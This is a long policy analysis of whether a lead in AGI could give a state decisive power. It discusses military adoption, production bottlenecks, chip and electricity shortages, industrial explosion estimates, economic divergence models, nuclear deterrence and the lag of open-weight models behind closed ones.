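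### How far armed forces have got

Evidence on armed forces is harder to interpret because it mostly shows that an army uses AI, and seldom how much of its work depends on it. In 2018, a year after the Pentagon launched Project Maven, Horowitz judged that no use of AI yet counted as a military innovation. Segal notes that by early 2026 American forces were using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. Anthropic had first released Claude only three years earlier, so a general-purpose model can reach a war quickly, at least in a supporting role.

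Anthropic and the Pentagon soon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while its forces were still using Claude. The technology worked well enough to use in a war, but the obstacle was a disagreement about who should control it, which is the kind of conflict Fearon has in mind.

China has spent the past decade on "military-civil fusion", a policy meant to move technologies such as AI quickly from companies to the People's Liberation Army. The policy may help China turn inventions into military products faster, but it doesn't show that Chinese units have changed how they fight. Those units have had little chance to find out what works, because China has not fought a large war since 1979.

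Jon Lindsay, who teaches international security at Georgia Tech, thinks that armies will need people however much they automate. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he argues that sensors can observe and weapons can act by themselves, but someone still has to judge what the fighting is for and what risks are worth taking. He also puts the chance of AGI appearing at close to zero, so he does not explain what would happen if it arrived. An AGI could supply much of the judgement he describes, though governments might still refuse to give it the authority to use that judgement.

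### Could AGI do the work of integration itself?

All these arguments rely on examples of technologies that could not help people adopt them. An AGI could train staff, rewrite old software, redesign a supply chain and draft new procedures. Aschenbrenner expects a capable enough AI to join a company much as a new remote employee would, using the same email and documents as its colleagues. The company would need to change little, and might find such an AI easier to adopt than earlier, weaker systems.

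AI laboratories provide the best evidence that organisations can adopt advanced AI quickly. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But AI laboratories are close to a best case for adoption, because their staff understand the technology, nearly all their work is digital, and engineers can test most changes quickly and undo the bad ones. Claude's share of the code is also a measure of activity, and Demirer and colleagues found that activity grew much faster than finished products did.

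*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a magical solvent for human institutions. Whether the criticism is right depends on what holds an institution back. If an air traffic control agency lacks skilled programmers, AGI could solve the problem. If it has a plan but politicians, airlines and controllers disagree about who should pay or whose jobs should change, more programmers will not settle the dispute. AGI would therefore speed up the adoption of AI most where the obstacle was a shortage of expertise.

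A state could also bypass its old institutions by creating new ones. Britain's launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906 made existing battleships obsolete, including its own. Chavez reports that this helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany did not have a large old fleet to convert or abandon. Germany never overtook Britain, however. Older terrorist groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt suicide bombing, while the newer al-Qaeda did.

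Horowitz treats an organisation's age as a sign of how rigid it is, but critics writing for H-Diplo, an academic network, argue that its size is a better measure. If large organisations are slow because many people have to agree, a new unit with a dozen officers and 10,000 AI agents might be productive and quick to change. It would still need money, weapons and legal authority, and the existing services would have reasons to oppose it.

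War can overcome some of this opposition. As drones came to dominate the fighting, Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for them in 2024. But it did not order all units to use the Delta software until three and a half years after the full-scale invasion, even though its survival was at stake and developers had started work on Delta before the invasion. War also pushes the enemy to adapt, so it does not necessarily favour the technological leader.

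AGI may also bring the leader's advantage sooner without making it last longer. If the leader is 12 months ahead and each side needs 36 months of work, the leader has the advantage from month 36 to month 48. If AGI cuts the leader's work to six months, and the rival's own AGI later does the same for the rival, the advantage lasts from month 6 to month 18. It still lasts 12 months but starts 30 months sooner, which gives the rival much less time to prepare.

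## What physical limits would AGI run into?

Many sceptics expect physical bottlenecks to determine how soon a lead in AGI turns into power. A bottleneck is a step that does not speed up when the others do, and so limits the speed of the whole process. AGI would make thinking fast and cheap, but thinking is only part of building a missile or a power station. Even an army that could reorganise itself overnight would still need chips, electricity, machinery and time to test its new weapons.

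### How one slow step holds back the rest

Computer engineers have a formula for bottlenecks, known as Amdahl's law. If step i takes a share fᵢ of the original time and becomes sᵢ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

A hypothetical weapons programme takes ten years, with four for design, two and a half for testing and three and a half for production. If AGI makes design 20 times as fast and testing twice as fast but doesn't speed up production, design takes 0.2 years, testing 1.25 and production 3.5, so the programme still takes 4.95 years. The formula gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ (0.4/20 + 0.25/2 + 0.35/1), or about 2.

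A much cleverer AI would barely help. If it made design 1,000 times as fast instead of 20 times, the state would save another ten weeks. Even if design and testing took no time, the programme would last three and a half years. Robots that sped up production would help far more, because production is now the longest step.

| What AGI speeds up | Design (years) | Testing (years) | Production (years) | Total (years) |
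|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Design 20 times, testing twice | 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.95 |
| The same, and production twice | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| The same, but production 5 times | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 2.15 |
| Design 20 times, testing 10 times, production 5 times | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.15 |

The example assumes that each step starts only when the previous one ends. A government in a hurry can overlap them, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project when it built plants to produce uranium and plutonium before it had a working bomb design. Some of the factories may then turn out to be the wrong ones.

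### Weak links in an economy

Economists apply a similar idea to whole economies in "weak-link" models, where the scarcest input holds down output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use one to estimate how much AI will speed up growth. In its simplest form, an economy's output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of many different tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so an economy with unlimited amounts of everything except one task would still have limited output.

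The full model also gives each task a weight. If the weights are the time shares in the weapons example and σ is 0.5, the economists' formula becomes the engineers' formula. A lower σ makes the bottlenecks tighter. The value of σ matters greatly if AGI makes half of all tasks unlimited and leaves the other half unchanged, and the two halves have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest possible output, compared with before |
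|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 between tasks, which matches the average in a review of studies on how easily machines replace labour. Other estimates for machines and labour are higher. Some recent ones run from 0.4 to 0.7, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks as well as by changing the mix of tasks.

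The history of computing gives these arguments some support. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently. Computing became so abundant that other inputs limited output and earned most of the income.

Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call the numbers preliminary, and their measure of past automation relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor objects that automation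 could come much earlier, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

The models allow an explosion once machines can do the last few tasks, so they are strongest as an argument about the years just after AGI, when machines still cannot do much of the physical work.

### Chips and memory

AI itself runs on scarce hardware. The processors in AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. In late 2026, demand for it is about twice the supply. Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026).

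Higher prices and more investment have not quickly ended the memory chip shortage. The contract price of a common memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026). Samsung has increased its investment but does not count on higher output, partly because newer types of memory need larger chips with more layers. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) quotes SK Hynix as blaming difficult production processes and the long time needed to build plants. A new $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

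Memory companies benefit when customers expect shortages, so their forecasts may be too gloomy. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors worry about a glut instead. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese company that buys these chips, expects supply to catch up in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Even the optimistic forecasts imply a wait of more than a year, longer than many of the leads people imagine between the United States and China.

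A state that built AGI in such a market could not quickly buy many more chips, but it could take them from other uses. Samsung expects smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 per cent in 2026, and a government could divert far more memory from phones to data centres. The shortage would also hold back rivals, so it may preserve the leader's advantage even as it slows everyone. SK Hynix has promised more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to customers with long-term contracts, so a leader that had signed early would keep its supply while a follower waited.

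### Electricity, machines and raw materials

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to work out which physical shortages would matter most if machines could do all human work. Binder uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. These show, for example, how much steel and electricity it takes to make machinery, and how much machinery it takes to make steel.

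Electricity generation would be slow to expand because the industry is already large and expansion takes a lot of equipment. Binder finds that generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts for other machines, are also in short supply, and new robot factories would need many of them.

Running AGI might take little power. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder assumes that a server drawing 12 kilowatts could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. At that rate, one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run the equivalent of 10 million workers. This figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If AGI needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, one gigawatt would run the equivalent of only about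 100,000 workers. Unless AGI is very inefficient, factories and furnaces would probably strain the grid more than AGI would.

Raw materials look less restrictive, at least for the first few doublings of the economy. Binder estimates that as miners turned to poorer ores, they might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead and zinc. That would lengthen the doubling time of a fully automated economy by only about a week. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's by current methods would use up most of the remaining supply. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

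Much larger economies would run into other shortages. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they calculate that raising the world's energy supply a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, while known and estimated resources come to about 6.6 billion. They expect better mining and substitutes to fill the gap, and the shortage would begin only after roughly a thirtyfold expansion.

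These calculations concern what is in the ground, but a rival that controls the processing of a material can create a shortage much sooner. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which go into the strong magnets in many robots and drones, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them. The United States could build its own refineries, but that would be another slow step.

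### Experiments that take a fixed time

Testing is harder to speed up than design because some experiments take a long time to produce results. A drug trial follows patients for months, and engineers studying how a material ages under pressure may have to wait for it to age. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such experiments, along with shortages of laboratory equipment, would slow research. They still think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

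They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years if thinking were all that mattered, and they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical obstacles. Even in their conservative scenario, they expect AI research effort to grow ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which leaves a lot of room for error.

Whether that is enough depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70 per cent and physical work and equipment 30 per cent, based on how American research budgets divide. They set the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1, so a ten-millionfold increase in thinking multiplies effective research about 80,000 times. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking could multiply it by more than 3.3.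 Nobody has measured the elasticity for research by machines far more capable than any scientist, and either value could reasonably be right.

They also examine a case in which researchers run out of useful experiments to do in parallel. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 1.7 times today's rate of progress. A ten-millionfold increase would bring progress to about 13 times today's pace, still enough for a century of progress in a decade. But good ideas also become harder to find as easier ones run out. They admit that with this included, "the case no longer seems clear".

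Their main reply is that AI would need fewer experiments. It could reuse old data, replace many physical tests with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the remaining tests. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one.

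But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies partly on supercomputer simulations to check that its warheads still work, but those simulations also draw on past data, from more than a thousand earlier tests. AI will probably shorten testing most for improved versions of familiar weapons. A sensor for finding submarines would still need testing at sea.

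MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that slow fields need not hold back average progress, because rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This argument holds for a century of progress in general, but it helps much less when a state needs one particular weapon, because progress in mathematics cannot make up for a failed missile test.

### Where a follower may be stronger

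If production is the bottleneck, a state can trail in AI and still have an advantage over the leader. In 2024, China made more goods than the United States, generated more electricity, and added robots and power stations much faster.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing output, by value | 17% | 28% |
| Electricity generated (terawatt-hours) | 4,400 | 10,000 |
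| New generating capacity (gigawatts) | 50 | 430 |
| New industrial robots installed | 34,000 | 295,000 |

The new Chinese capacity is mostly solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, so the gap in added electricity is smaller than the gap in added capacity. Even so, a country that builds this much every year has the factories, engineers and permits to keep building.

In the hypothetical weapons programme, the leader would need 4.95 years if AGI did not speed up production. A follower that got the same AI a year later, but had enough factories to produce the weapons in half the time, would need 3.2 years. It would finish 4.2 years after the leader's breakthrough, nine months before the leader. A lead in AI matters more when robots can also do the building. If robots made production five times as fast for both sides, the leader would finish first, after 2.15 years, and the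 follower would finish 2.8 years after the leader's breakthrough.

China is weaker at making chips, which robots need. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States can also draw on allies with large manufacturing industries, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, though they might not let it use their factories. Comparing only the United States and China therefore makes China look somewhat stronger than it is.

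MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could expand industry faster than democracies by forcing people to save more and by ignoring environmental rules. Forethought's podcast page *When will AI transform the physical world* raises the possibility that such a state could win the race for industrial dominance even after losing the race to AGI. In that case, the country that led in AGI would have helped its rival by showing it what to build.

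### Robots that build robots

The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that AGI would remove the largest bottleneck, human labour. A country that doubled its factories today would not have the workers to staff the new ones. If robots could do the work, factories could make robots and parts for more factories, and output would keep growing by itself. Forethought's researchers call this an industrial explosion.

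Binder argues that AGI would make such robots possible, because a system able to do every job that people do remotely could also control a robot. Robot hardware is already fairly good, and its main weakness has been control. He estimates that a $30,000 robot that replaced labour at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. TechRadar reports that Micron, another memory maker, expects a humanoid robot to need at least 200 gigabytes of memory. At the September 2026 price for common chips, that would add about $4,800 to the cost and delay the payback by a week. The added cost would not deter buyers, but a shortage of chips might limit how many robots could be built.

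The estimates of how fast output could double vary widely.

| Stage | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| First doubling of electricity generation (Binder) | About 4 years |
| Second doubling of electricity generation (Binder) | About 2 years |
| Fully automated economy, allowing for construction delays (Binder) | Between 1 and 2 years |
| Automated factories that take 2 years to copy themselves (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | About 2.5 years |
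| Possible peak rate with advanced technology (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Days or weeks |

MacAskill and Moorhouse base the last figure on living things, which also build copies of themselves. Fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week under ideal conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not confident that industry could match this, and the comparison is a poor guide to the first years after AGI, when the machines would still be much like today's. They estimate that output could double every few years in that period, or possibly every few months.

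Binder assumes no new science, which makes his estimate cautious, but he also makes the bold assumption that machines can already do every task, with a few possible exceptions. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. The bottleneck formula gives the same limit, since 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. Binder and the weak-link economists disagree mainly about how many tasks would stay with humans and for how long.

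Several readers of Binder's analysis suspect that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could expand a slow industry by starting more plants at once. The memory shortage of 2026 shows how long that expansion can take when only a few companies have the know-how. An EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), objected more broadly that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

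A government can gain a military advantage without doubling the whole economy. American factories built about 19,000 aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output in that one priority sector doubled roughly every 15 months. They did this with human workers, largely by shifting people and materials from civilian industry. Converting old factories can also shorten a programme. In the invented example, production takes three and a half years. If two of those years are spent building a new factory, and a state can convert an old one in six months instead, the whole programme takes 3.45 years rather than 4.95. Binder expects similar conversion on a larger scale, with investors buying up machinery and idle factories as soon as AGI arrives.

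Binder notes that once output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a state four times its rival's production. But in his model, electricity supply takes four years to double for the first time. A state with a 12-month lead would spend most of that slow early period with its rival close behind, and its new power stations and robot factories would be hard to hide from satellites.

### Weapons that need little matter

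Some dangerous technologies would avoid most of these limits. Cyberweapons need no factories, and biological weapons need little material because a pathogen copies itself. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because many things have to work before an economy grows, but may speed up the harm, because an attacker only has to break one of them. He gives the financial system and a virology laboratory as examples of what a hacker might target.

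A weapon that contains little material can still take a large industry to make. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to make that plutonium and the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A smaller design would still have required reactors and chemical plants.

A contagious pathogen would need far less industry to make, but it would be a bad tool for ruling other countries. It could spread back to the state that released it, and it would not stop a nuclear-armed victim from retaliating. A state that wanted to use one safely would first have to make hundreds of millions of vaccine doses and distribute them to its own population without its rivals noticing.

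## Could the leader's economy outgrow everyone else's?

If machines can build more machines, a state might come to dominate others without inventing a decisive weapon, if its economy grew so much faster that theirs became negligible in comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest of the world.

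The Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent for dominance than it seems. Britain industrialised first, but its share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to about 8 per cent in 1900, by which time the United States had overtaken it.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson examines whether AGI could produce a much larger gap. He calls his analysis speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. The scenario interests him because the leader could outgrow other countries without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

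### Two kinds of growth

According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. If a leader's economy is 1.25 times the size of its rival's and both grow by 10 per cent a year, the leader's will still be 1.25 times the size of its rival's in nine years.

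The result changes if larger economies grow faster. A simple equation for this, with Y as the size of the economy and t as time in years, is

dY/dt = 0.1Y²

If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and an economy of size 1 grows at 10 per cent a year, then one of size 0.8 grows at 8 per cent and one of size 2 at 20 per cent. An economy that starts at size Y₀ has size Y₀ ÷ (1 − 0.1Y₀t) after t years. These figures are invented.

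| Year | Leader | Rival | Leader's size relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.25 times |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 times |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 times |

The formula makes the leader's economy infinite in year 10, so no real economy could follow it for long.

The rival reaches size 1 in the middle of year 3 and then repeats everything the leader did, always two and a half years later. The gap in size widens because the leader grows more and more in that time. Davidson gives a more realistic version. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both followed the same accelerating path until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings. The leader's economy would then be 128 times larger and would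 produce more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

The invented example assumes that both countries have AGI from the start, that they neither trade nor copy each other, and that neither runs short of any resource. It also assumes that doubling an economy doubles its growth rate, and the result depends heavily on this. If doubling the economy raised its growth rate only from 10 to 10.7 per cent, the leader's economy would be 1.28 times the size of the other country's after nine years.

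### Why growth might speed up with size

Robots that build more robots would raise a country's growth rate, because it could then add workers as easily as machines, but they would not by themselves make that rate keep rising. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double every year assumes no new science. Two such economies would both double every year regardless of size, so the larger one would stay larger by the same proportion. Its proportional lead would grow only if it had started earlier.

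Growth accelerates only if a country gains new ideas as well as machines and workers. A country that doubles its machines and workers can copy every factory and double its output. It can also employ twice as many researchers, and each idea they find improves every factory. Output then more than doubles, so the country can invest more and grow faster still.

Land complicates this, because nobody can copy it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a number, β, for how much output rises when an economy doubles every input it can copy while its technology stays the same. Output is multiplied by 2 to the power β, so β is 1 if copying works perfectly and lower if land or some other fixed input limits production. With the paper's estimate of what ideas contribute, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, which means doubling the inputs has to raise output by only about 60 per cent. Land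 earns far less than a third of income in modern economies, so β probably starts well above that threshold. As the economy grew, though, land, energy or minerals might become much scarcer and hold it back, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's models.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* assesses nine objections to the idea of explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that such growth is plausible but not certain enough to be confident about. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most economists expect far less, usually a few percentage points at best, as with earlier general-purpose technologies.

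Even if ideas do make growth accelerate, the largest country would not necessarily pull away, because ideas cross borders. Denmark's economy is tiny next to America's, but Danes are roughly as productive as Americans because they use the same technology. If ideas keep spreading, growth depends on the size of the whole world economy, and large and small countries speed up together. To outgrow the others, the leader would have to keep its ideas from spreading.

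### Trading partners and suppliers

Trade also lets small economies grow like a large one. In the invented example, suppose the leader faces two rivals of size 0.8 that trade so freely with each other that they grow as one economy of size 1.6. Under the same equation that made the leader dominant before, the leader reaches size 2 by year 5, while the rivals reach a combined size of 8.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to do so, and he thinks AGI might raise the United States above that share. If its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, roughly as Britain's did, it would produce about 72 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives China about two-thirds. But Britain started from 1 per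 cent and took four centuries, so its rise is weak evidence about whether a country that already has a quarter of the world economy could do the same.

A bloc of allies could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent, a majority they would lose if Canada left. Members might also worry about being excluded later. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and make the other 49 irrelevant, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together. A single country would have less to fear, since its government could stop a region from breaking away.

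The leader would need its partners for their knowledge as well as their size. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that American companies such as Nvidia make advanced AI chips in partnership with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Without these foreign companies, the United States would have to rediscover much of what they know.

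Davidson thinks a determined leader would accept the lost output from an end to trade. If trade ended suddenly and every country's output fell to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, in about seven weeks. The assumption of equal losses favours the leader, though. If it began with 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while countries that kept their chip industry lost nothing, its share would fall to a third.

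The leader's suppliers could bargain with it. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong, Davidson suggests that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the company in second place. A commenter who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson expects this would take many months, because ASML built its factories from years of its suppliers' output and keeps much of its knowledge offline or in employees' heads. The leader could also build up its own suppliers gradually while still trading, which would cost less but give the others more time.

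### Keeping the technology at home

One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries would copy or buy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to make robots with the machines they already have. *The industrial explosion* (2025), another analysis of growth after AGI, suggests that AI-directed human labour of this kind could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. But the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax them.

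American AI companies might keep much of the profit from selling to German manufacturers, particularly if there were only one such company. If several competed, the manufacturers could bargain for a larger share. If the US government wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's, it would have to ban many of these sales. The ban would make the country poorer for a time, send customers to Chinese AI companies, and anger American businesses and democratic allies.

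Davidson doubts that the United States would do this as it is now governed. He can imagine it after a coup, if a small group used obedient AIs to run the government and economy. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to shut out authoritarian countries together, building on their existing controls on chip exports. That would leave the leading state with a large share of the world economy but dependent on partners it could not control.

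Rivals that got the same systems later would still fall behind for a while. Suppose a rival with an equally large economy follows the same path as the leader, 12 months later.

| Time for output to double | Leader's size relative to a rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|
| 23 years (growth of about 3 per cent a year) | 1.03 times |
| 4 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
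| 1 month | About 4,100 times |

To produce 99 per cent of world output, the leader needs to be about 6.6 doublings ahead of everyone else combined. That would take a lead of more than six years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, or about seven months at one doubling a month. The argument that the leader could outgrow everyone else is therefore weak for the first years after AGI, and becomes strong only if industry can later copy itself within weeks.

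The commenter on Davidson's post thought copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader progresses at 100 times the normal speed, it makes 50 years of normal progress in six months, so a product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers, working at human speed, had taken it apart and understood it. Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI too, and that copying a product should be easier than inventing it because they start with more clues. It turned out that the commenter had assumed only the leader had superintelligence, and he accepted that copying might be almost 100 times as fast if other countries had it as well. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be too large for Germany to overcome using inferior Chinese AI, at least until AI progress slowed and good AI became available to everyone.

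Shares of GDP can also mislead in such an unusual period. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", because it depends on how statisticians compare prices as new goods appear. A country might have most of the world's GDP because of its valuable software and still make fewer missiles than its rival. Binder counts physical output instead, which is a better guide to military power.

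### Could a vast economy overcome nuclear weapons?

A state that produced 99 per cent of the world's physical output would not necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that massive growth from AGI would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, at least for taking territory, because a secure second strike protects even a state with a tiny economy. Sam Winter-Levy made the same objection to Davidson in an exchange that Davidson posted under his article, pointing out that the United States cannot dominate North Korea even though its economy is about 1,000 times as large.

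Davidson conceded that he should have dealt with this. He replied that a country with such a large economy would also gain a large lead in technology, and would probably at some point be able to remove its rival's second strike. According to the summary of a Forethought podcast with him, a country with twice its rival's GDP would have a 30-year lead. Output has recently taken that long to double, so the estimate works if both countries are on the same path and the larger one is further along. But an economy can be larger without being more advanced. India's is several times the size of Switzerland's, and India is not decades ahead in technology. If the leader grew by building more of the same factories, as in Binder's calculation, it would have many more weapons but not necessarily the technology to find its rival's submarines.

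Sheer wealth could still make missile defence affordable for the leader. Suppose a rival spends 5 per cent of its output on nuclear missiles, and stopping them costs the leader ten times as much. A leader with an economy of equal size would have to spend half its output on defence, but one with an economy 100 times larger would have to spend only 0.5 per cent. The rival could then no longer rely on defence being too expensive, as it can today, though it could still rely on defence being imperfect or on weapons that do not arrive by missile.

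The leader could also use its wealth to buy allies and control trade. It might offer its AI and robots to any country that stopped trading with a rival. This would work best against states that depend on imports and have no nuclear weapons. A large nuclear power with its own food, energy and factories could hold out much longer, though it would become poorer relative to everyone else and might lose its influence abroad.

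Space offers the leader more room to grow, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson thinks a country could use a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's resources. Otherwise its rivals would catch up once technology reached its limits and growth stopped. But it isn't clear that the leader could claim more than its share. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the resources in space, particularly if others saw what was at stake and hurried to claim theirs.

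One commenter on the LessWrong version suggests that space would also free the leader from nuclear deterrence about 50 years after the intelligence explosion, because a country with most of its industry and many of its people off the Earth could survive a nuclear attack. Until then, its rivals' missiles could reach its cities, launch sites and power stations. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty while it expanded. A nuclear-armed rival that did not believe the promise would have reason to risk war early, while it could still do the leader serious harm.

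## How long would a lead last once rivals respond?

Besides going to war or submitting, a rival that distrusted the leader's promises could try to catch up, sabotage the leader's AI projects or join other states against the leader. Whether these responses would stop a lead in AGI from becoming decisive depends largely on how long they take.

### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on how quickly rivals catch up comes from comparing open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models and American companies make the leading closed ones, so the gap between the two is a rough measure of how far China trails the United States.

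Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. This method favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the older closed model. If Epoch required it to score higher than the closed model, the gap would be six months.

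AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent Chinese models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best of them, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar conclusion. On a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

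Later estimates are no smaller. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on hacking. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief claims a gap of only two to three months but cites no source.

The true lead is probably larger than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often access Chinese models through outside companies that may run them badly.

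American companies do not always release their best models. If Chinese models trail released American ones by six months, and American companies hold each new model back for three months, the real lead is nine months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but most release their best models for anyone to download.

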